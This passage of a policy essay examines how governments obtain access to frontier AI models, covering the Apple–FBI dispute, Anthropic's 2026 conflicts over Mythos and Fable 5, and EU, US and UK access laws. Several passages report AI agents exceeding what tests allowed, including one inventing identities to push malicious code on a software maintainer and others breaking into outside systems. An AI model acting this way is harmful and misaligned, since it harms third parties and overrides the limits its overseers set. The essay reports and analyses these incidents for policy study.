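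That choice led to a confrontation after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone. Apple handed over the phone's backups from its servers, and its engineers advised investigators on how to get more data. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. The government had a warrant, and the attacker's employer, which owned the phone, had consented to the search. Apple refused, arguing that no law required it to build such a tool and that someone could use the tool on other phones.

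The Justice Department dropped the case in March, after an outside firm had opened the phone, so no higher court decided who was right. The department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had not pursued all its own options before going to court. The head of one FBI unit knew of a contractor that was about 90 percent of the way to a solution.

Microsoft sued the Justice Department in April 2016 over court orders that stopped it from telling customers about demands for their data. It had received nearly 2,600 of these orders in 18 months, and about two-thirds had no end date. Microsoft kept answering lawful demands during the suit. It dropped the case in October 2017, after the department told prosecutors to limit most such orders to a year.

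### What the transparency reports show

If these conflicts had ended cooperation, the companies' reports on government requests should show it. The table compares 2013 with 2016, the year of Apple's refusal. The last row gives the US intelligence agencies' estimate of how many people and organisations they target under the law behind PRISM.

| Measure | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests to Google worldwide, January to June | about 25,900 | about 44,900 |
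| Share of those requests for which Google produced some data | 65% | 64% |
| Government requests to Facebook worldwide, January to June | about 26,000 | about 59,000 |
| Share of US requests for which Facebook produced some data | 79% | 81% |
| Surveillance targets under the 2008 law, full year | 89,138 | 106,469 |

Companies kept disclosing data under government compulsion. Government requests rose by about 74 percent at Google and more than doubled at Facebook, while the share that produced data hardly changed. The number of surveillance targets reached 204,968 in 2019. Some of the growth came from the companies gaining users, but governments probably would not have sent so many more requests if the companies had stopped answering them.

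These figures are a weaker measure of the quality of the help, because a request counts as successful if a company hands over anything, even just a name and an email address. An investigator who wanted the messages on a locked phone could get much less than before without any change in the percentages.

Voluntary help also continued in some areas. American law lets a company give police data without a warrant if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Facebook reported more of these emergency disclosures in the years after the Snowden leaks. Apple kept the keys to most of its customers' online backups. Reuters reported in 2020 that, after the FBI objected, Apple had dropped a plan to stop holding them. The companies mostly cut back on open-ended technical help and on access that could embarrass them in front of customers.

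Government claims about lost access also need checking. The FBI told Congress that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted some phones more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

The steady figures are only limited reassurance about AI. Google kept producing data because courts could order it to, while CAISI and UK AISI depend on a company's consent. An AI company also cannot copy Apple's solution exactly, because it has to test its models to sell and improve them, and it learns from those tests what the models can do. But it could choose not to run an awkward test, or not to write down the result.

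Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from Apple with one kind of user data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps data from customers of Fable 5 for 30 days to detect and study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Customers disliked this policy, which also gives the government more records to request.

### Gaps in access before 2026

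Companies had withheld models from governments before any serious conflict began. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces UK AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting where Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how quickly AI's abilities were growing. At a summit that November, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. They did not settle which models would be tested, for how long or with what kind of access.

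In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute any pre-release access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Another industry source objected to having to satisfy a different government in every country, and said the relationship with the American institute came first. Companies had also asked Britain how long its tests would take and what feedback they would receive. These were practical complaints about a new and untried office that was not in conflict with any of the companies.

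Within months, companies were sharing more with governments. The British and American governments' AI institutes had just agreed to test models together and share access, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and by December the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes further work in 2025, when both companies reported on projects with the two governments to strengthen the companies' safeguards. The British institute said developers had given it deep access to their systems.

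In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. TIME reported that the British institute had received the model only after its release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had checked the model. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give a government full access to a model after releasing it. The parliamentarians were concerned that testing after a release leaves officials no time to prepare.

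Google seems to have changed its practice. A parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to Google DeepMind having provided Gemini 3 before release. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same, but the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a running commentary on testing. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but he did not name xAI or Meta.

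Meta's best-known refusal came in July 2025, when it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is still bound by the law, which the European Commission gained powers to enforce in August 2026. In September, Meta and five other companies made voluntary promises by signing the White House pact.

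When relations with governments were fairly good, companies still withheld access for ordinary reasons, such as rushed releases, unclear procedures and legal objections. A gap in access during a conflict could have the same causes.

### What continued while Anthropic was suing

Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuits against the government are the best available test of whether a conflict ends the sharing of AI models, and in this case the sharing continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in early May a government spokesperson said CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" under updated agreements. Anthropic had therefore agreed to new terms with one part of the government while suing another.

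It also kept providing models. Anthropic says that in the weeks before it launched Fable 5 in early June, it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations for thousands of hours in total to attack the model's safeguards. The company said this while defending itself against the government's decision to restrict the model, but officials would have known whether it was true.

Anthropic's work with the intelligence agencies reportedly went beyond testing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If that is accurate, Anthropic kept giving expert help that it could easily have reduced without breaking off relations. The White House also wanted the relationship to continue and was drafting guidance to let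 agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

A company that keeps sharing information with a government may not be doing so out of goodwill. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request, because refusing might bring further penalties. On this view, a conflict can increase sharing, at least for a while. Anthropic also had other reasons to cooperate, such as its stated belief in government testing and the revenue it could earn from other agencies. The public record does not show which reason mattered most, or whether testers received as much information as they would have without the lawsuits.

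Britain was not a party to the dispute, and its testing also continued through the spring. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos a month after its first evaluation. The newer version completed the 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and solved a second exercise that no model had solved before.

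In late July the institute was testing Mythos 5 with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. A worried company would probably withdraw this kind of access first. The results were embarrassing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, eWeek reports, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

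UK AISI published its findings on 4 August. In October, Anthropic and the institute published further analyses on the same day, so they were still able to coordinate after the tests went badly.

### How the EU gained and lost Mythos

The European Union had much more trouble getting access. Anthropic shared Mythos only through Project Glasswing, which let selected partners find and fix flaws in their own software. By May the European Commission had met the company four or five times and still had no access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI had meanwhile given the Commission one of its new models. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

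Washington was already involved, so the delay does not by itself show that Anthropic was unwilling. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic believed it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, and a Bloomberg report that the administration had blocked, on national security grounds, at least some of the company's attempts to add partners. The delay may also have suited Anthropic. RUSI notes that AI companies are reluctant to give models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator and could later use what it learns to enforce the law. But Anthropic had less reason to fear ENISA, whose main job is to help defend networks.

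Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, and within days Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. The Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June. News reports disagree about whether ENISA already had access by then. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the organisations that the order cut off. An earlier Next Web article, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, describes only an offer. Later reports that ENISA first gained access in September support the earlier article, so the EU probably lost promised access rather than a model it was already using.

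European officials then had to negotiate with Washington. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. When the US government relaxed the order on 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, but Anthropic said it would still coordinate with the government before expanding access to international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

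ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after a wait of about three months. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, who credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models. But Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA could not use the newer version.

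The order did not single out Europe in practice, which is a fair objection to calling it a weapon against Europe. IAPP points out in a later commentary that Americans also lost access to the two models, and that Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere. But American organisations got Mythos back first, and no European government had a say in when its own access would return. An ally can therefore lose a model even after persuading the company to share it.

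The damage to security cooperation may have been smaller than the political reaction suggested. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* finds that European and American cyber specialists still trusted each other after years of working together. It also warns that Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, so allies that lost access to American models could use Chinese ones instead.

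### Washington's request about Britain

Britain's access became less secure in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That appears to conflict with the earlier accounts of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says only that this was a first for Anthropic's models.

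Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the decision kept the model from one of the government teams best able to find its dangers.

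A possible explanation appeared two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes an unnamed official saying that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

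Such a policy could explain why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed this. The British test of Astra only shows that the policy, if it was already in force, could still leave UK AISI time to test a model before its launch. The institute had published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 a month earlier, and Anthropic may instead have wanted stronger controls on tests that could reach the open internet. It may even have resented the publicity, although the findings also covered an OpenAI model and OpenAI still provided Astra.

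Simple hostility towards Washington probably doesn't explain why Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to Britain, with which it had no known quarrel. A hostile company would have withheld the model from the Americans. Conflict could still matter indirectly, because a company under pressure may well protect its relationship with the government that can hurt it most, even if other governments lose out.

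In October the administration reversed its request, and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This suggests that the gap over Mythos 5.1 was temporary. Britain apparently lost and regained permission to receive American models early within three weeks, though neither its own law nor the companies' known views had changed.

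### The redactions in METR's assessment

Companies withhold some information for reasons that have little to do with governments. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI that helped with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

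The safety reason for the redactions is serious. If rivals learned which methods made AI research faster, they might copy them, and governments would have less time to prepare. The redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, because the same information would help competitors catch up. Outsiders cannot separate the two motives without seeing the redacted passages.

The redactions limited what readers could check, but METR had seen the evidence and could publish its own conclusion, even if it disagreed with the company. It said that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had understated the acceleration. An official who had only the published assessment would know METR's estimate but could not test the reasoning behind it. For a government deciding how urgently to act, such an assessment is more useful than none but much less useful than having its own experts read the evidence.

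### Refusal, delay, narrower access and denial

A government can lose access in at least four ways, and the evidence that conflict causes them is uneven.

| Outcome | Clearest case | Apparent reason | Did conflict with a government cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Apple's refusal to write new software in 2016 | Objection to a particular demand | Partly, after years of dispute over encryption |
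| Delay | ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | American clearance and export controls | Partly, but the conflict was between Anthropic and Washington |
| Narrower access | The redactions in METR's assessment | Fear of helping other developers | No sign of it |
| State-imposed denial | The export controls of June 2026 | American security concerns, perhaps with some political hostility | Possibly, though the company wanted to share |

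The evidence is strongest for state-imposed denial, because the US government issued an order, Anthropic described it publicly and foreign users lost access to the models within hours. Anthropic was willing to share, and was trying to reach more users, including a European agency, when the government stopped it in June. Growth may still make such orders more common by making the models more valuable.

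Informal government control may affect sharing as much as formal orders do. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that, by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval of the partners who would get early access to their most advanced models, though the White House called participation voluntary. OpenAI had also limited an earlier release at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes Altman's memo telling staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". When a company follows such a request, a foreign government may see only that it has lost access.

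No AI company is publicly known to have refused to let its own government test a model because of a dispute with that government. Anthropic had better reason to refuse in 2026 than any other company, and the known evidence suggests it did not. But this is one company over less than a year, and Anthropic has supported government testing more strongly than most. A company that valued such testing less might have refused.

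Under the theory of repeated dealings, narrower access is the most likely outcome, and it is also the hardest to detect. UK AISI's July tests show that Anthropic still provided models with reduced safeguards. No comparable public evidence shows how many days CAISI had with each model, whether it received reasoning records, or how quickly engineers answered its questions before and after the lawsuits, so outsiders can only guess whether the disputes have reduced this kind of help.

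Outsiders can track government demands for user data partly because the companies fought to publish the figures. In 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court to let them report how many national security demands they received. The government agreed in January 2014 to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges. No AI company or testing office regularly publishes equivalent figures for government access to models.

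## Laws that require access, and laws that make sharing safer

While relations with AI companies are good, governments can prepare for a breakdown, most obviously by passing laws that secure some of what they now get by agreement. By the end of 2026 the European Union had broad powers to demand information from AI companies, and three American states had passed laws requiring some reports, while the US and British governments still relied mainly on consent. The drawback of compulsion is that a company required to answer questions may answer them through lawyers. Older laws on aviation and network security lessen this drawback by protecting people and companies that report problems.

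### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission three powers over developers of general-purpose AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to obey the Act, reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

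A further regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), defines what access means. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. Officials can also make the company switch off logging that would show what they were testing. The published terms of CAISI's agreements do not go nearly as far.

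However, the Act does not oblige companies to hand over every new model before release. A company must tell the Commission once it realises that a model in development will rank among the most capable, and it must report serious incidents. But the Commission can evaluate a particular model only if it has a reason to. Officials could therefore know for months that a powerful model was coming without having tested it.

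*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that refuses to provide information, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation, although Christoph gives a lower limit for these offences. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales.

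Whether that would deter a company depends on how likely officials are to catch it. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost Anthropic $1.4 billion in revenue if it lost every sale of the new model, and $277 million if most customers kept paying for the old one. Suppose a company was certain that disclosing a result would cause this delay, and weighed only the lost revenue against the fine. It would hide the result if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was below about 68 percent in the first case, or 14 percent in the second.

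The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may struggle to make detection that likely. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

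### The first uses of the European powers

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on time.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not write to every developer. Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, explained that it had already been in close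 dialogue with some of them, as quoted in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to officials early.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

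On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The case may depend on an exemption for research, since both breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. If the lawyers are right, Europe's powers are weakest before a company puts a model on sale, when early warning would be most useful.

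Enforcement could also be expensive for Europe, because the US government has responded to fines on American technology companies with trade threats. Even with a legal right to inspect a model, European officials would have to decide whether using that right is worth risking a tariff.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws rely on reports and do not give the state a right to test a model.

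| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Between 2 and 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
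| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials demand the model? | Yes | No | No |

California also requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These developers must regularly send the emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries give the state some information about unreleased models even if a company has left every voluntary arrangement.

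The California law defines a reportable incident narrowly. It covers catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report either case.

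The penalty is also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that xAI met California's requirements with a framework that described its precautions in brief and general terms, and that the state had no realistic way to demand more. New York's office can write some rules of its own, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies closely. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

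### The missing federal law

The US government can more easily stop a company from supplying a model than make the company explain it. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it used export powers that Congress did not write with AI in mind. Bullock argues that officials were apparently surprised and gave the company no due process, whether or not the danger justified the decision.

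The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026. It would make CAISI a permanent agency outside NIST, with $100 million a year. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as they do in California, but the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what they wrote. Licensed private auditors would regularly judge whether the companies' precautions were adequate. Bullock calls it the best federal plan so far but notes that, although CAISI could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor, it might not be able to make the company fix what the auditor found.

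In return for these duties, the draft would block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Lawyers call this preemption. The AI industry has wanted it for some time because companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states, written by governments with few AI experts.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Republicans later left preemption out of that year's defence bill. President Trump called for a single federal standard that November and signed an executive order to promote one in December, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The administration then had agencies challenge state rules and pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah,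 according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

If Congress blocked state laws before creating federal duties, it would remove nearly all the binding reporting rules that American frontier developers face. Replacing those laws with stronger federal rules would be a reasonable trade, and Bullock thinks many opponents would accept it. He opposes the draft as written because courts would probably read its preemption clause broadly enough to also remove laws unrelated to catastrophic risk.

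Anthropic (2026) sets a stricter condition in a policy framework it published in June. It would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the subjects those rules covered. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the Democrats' midterm victory will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

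### Britain's preference for agreement abroad

UK AISI has no compulsory powers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this in August, telling Reuters that the institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He said he would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (Sandle).

In September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

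Beginning abroad makes sense because a British law could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but could not override an American order forbidding the company to share it. Under such an order, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market, and Britain accounts for only about 3 percent of the world economy. A British law would have been of little use in September if Washington had issued an order instead of a request.

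Waiting is also risky, because events that same month showed how quickly Britain could lose its access. International agreement may take years, and a crisis could come first. In the meantime, Parliament could pass a short bill that only gave the government the power to demand information. It has already given Ofcom, the communications regulator, such a power over online platforms. Companies that defy Ofcom's demands can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, and their senior managers can be prosecuted.

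A law requiring tests would be harder to write. eWeek points out that legislators would have to decide whether testers get only the underlying model or a complete agent with tools, passwords and internet access. Such an agent can do things the model alone cannot, as the summer's incidents showed.

### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

Critics of laws that require access argue that officials would get legally correct documents instead of frank conversations. An engineer who trusts a tester may mention an odd result that nobody has explained yet. If a wrong or incomplete answer could bring a fine, a lawyer is likely to advise her to answer only the question asked.

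xAI's framework shows that minimal compliance happens, but it does not show that the law caused it. To blame the law, a critic would need evidence that xAI had been more forthcoming before, or would have been without it. For a company that would otherwise volunteer very little, even a thin document is a gain. The risk is greater with companies that already share freely, since they may start treating the legal minimum as enough.

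Europe's experience has been mildly encouraging. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks as the Commission's preferred tool, with formal powers for cases where talks fail. The Commission held informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before sending formal requests, and both companies replied to the requests. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies has seen the replies, so it is too early to judge whether the formal requests produced better information than the documents the companies had volunteered.

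The threat of a fine probably works best for facts that officials can describe in advance, such as test scores, dates and the number of incidents. It works badly for suspicions and half-understood problems, because officials cannot ask for something they have not imagined. Governments need both kinds of information, and have had some success getting the second by promising not to punish the people who provide it.

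### What aviation and cybersecurity did

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report before sharing the lessons, and send the person who filed it a dated receipt.

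FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the FAA may still record the violation. Aviation workers now file roughly 100,000 reports a year.

This scheme would need changes to work for AI companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an agent with unusual hacking skills could come from only a few companies. An AI company would also have more money at stake than a pilot reporting their own error, because its report could affect billions of dollars in sales.

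A separate FAA programme for airlines is a closer comparison, and it has failed badly at least once. Airlines that disclose a violation, stop it immediately and fix the cause can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for about another week, but an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million. When officials are too close to a company, a programme meant to protect those who report can shield the company from all consequences.

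The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a company from lawsuits for sharing signs of a cyberattack with the government or other companies, as long as it shares them in the way the law prescribes. Officials must withhold the information from public records requests and cannot use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The law would not cover much of what an AI tester wants, such as evidence that a model can help design a pathogen.

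Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Companies could still share information, but their lawyers had to decide whether the old protections covered what they sent. In November, Congress restored the Act until the end of January, and it later extended it to September 2026. The Great American AI Act would renew it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law that expires often is unreliable protection, because a company deciding whether to build a reporting system has to consider whether the law will still cover it in a few months.

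Legal protection alone doesn't guarantee sharing, however, because participants also need to find the exchange useful. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, even though the law was in force throughout.

### Separating those who learn from those who punish

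Pilots were willing to report under the aviation scheme because the people who received the reports could not punish them. An AI law could copy this by having a technical office receive test results and incident reports while a separate agency enforced the rules. The law would need to bar the office from passing most of what it learned to the enforcement agency, since a new director might not keep a predecessor's promise to withhold it.

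In theory, this should make companies share more of their bad results. In the earlier example of safety scores from 0 to 100, a company stayed silent about scores up to 40 if disclosure hurt it as much as losing 20 points. If legal protection cut the harm to 5 points, it would stay silent only about scores up to 10.

Protection should have limits. A company that could escape punishment by confessing would have less reason to be careful, so enforcers must remain free to use evidence they find independently. The technical office would also have to pass on reports of crimes, deliberate concealment and imminent danger to life.

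A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure combines compulsion with this kind of protection. It calls for operators to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and prevents regulators from punishing them based on the report alone. If an operator doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators, so operators do better to report than to wait for officials to ask.

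Current AI laws do this only partly. California's emergency office receives incident reports and its attorney general brings the lawsuits, but the office may pass reports to other agencies. In Europe, the AI Office both receives the information and enforces the Act. Under the Commission's July regulation, a company that volunteers documents for a formal investigation also agrees that the Commission may show them, with safeguards, to another company under investigation. This may lead some companies to volunteer less.

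The Great American AI Act would create the same problem in the United States by giving CAISI the power to penalise companies, which now trust it partly because it cannot punish them. Congress could avoid this by putting testing and penalties in separate offices. Britain could easily do the same, because UK AISI is not a regulator and a new law could leave it that way.

Separation has drawbacks. Enforcers may act on poor information while the technical office has better information and doesn't share it. The public also learns less, and would have to trust that the technical office was not hiding a company's failures to stay on good terms with it.

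### Protecting companies from the state

A company will be more willing to share information if it knows what officials can do with it. The company should know in advance what standard it must meet, receive the evidence against it, have time to respond and be able to appeal to a court that can overturn the decision. The law should also require officials to protect trade secrets and the models themselves, since a government copy of a model's weights would be another target for thieves.

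The EU's rules contain most of these protections. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the technical means, conditions and deadline. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers can normally see the full file. Experts who test a model must disclose conflicts of interest and keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

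In urgent cases, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm. A government needs a power like this for real emergencies, but an official under political pressure might claim an emergency in order to use it.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had no right to see the risk assessment in advance. Such a right would not have settled their disagreement over surveillance and weapons, but it would have let the company correct the error about its access to installed models. Other AI companies were watching and might have concluded that sharing technical details with officials was risky.

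### The power to block a release

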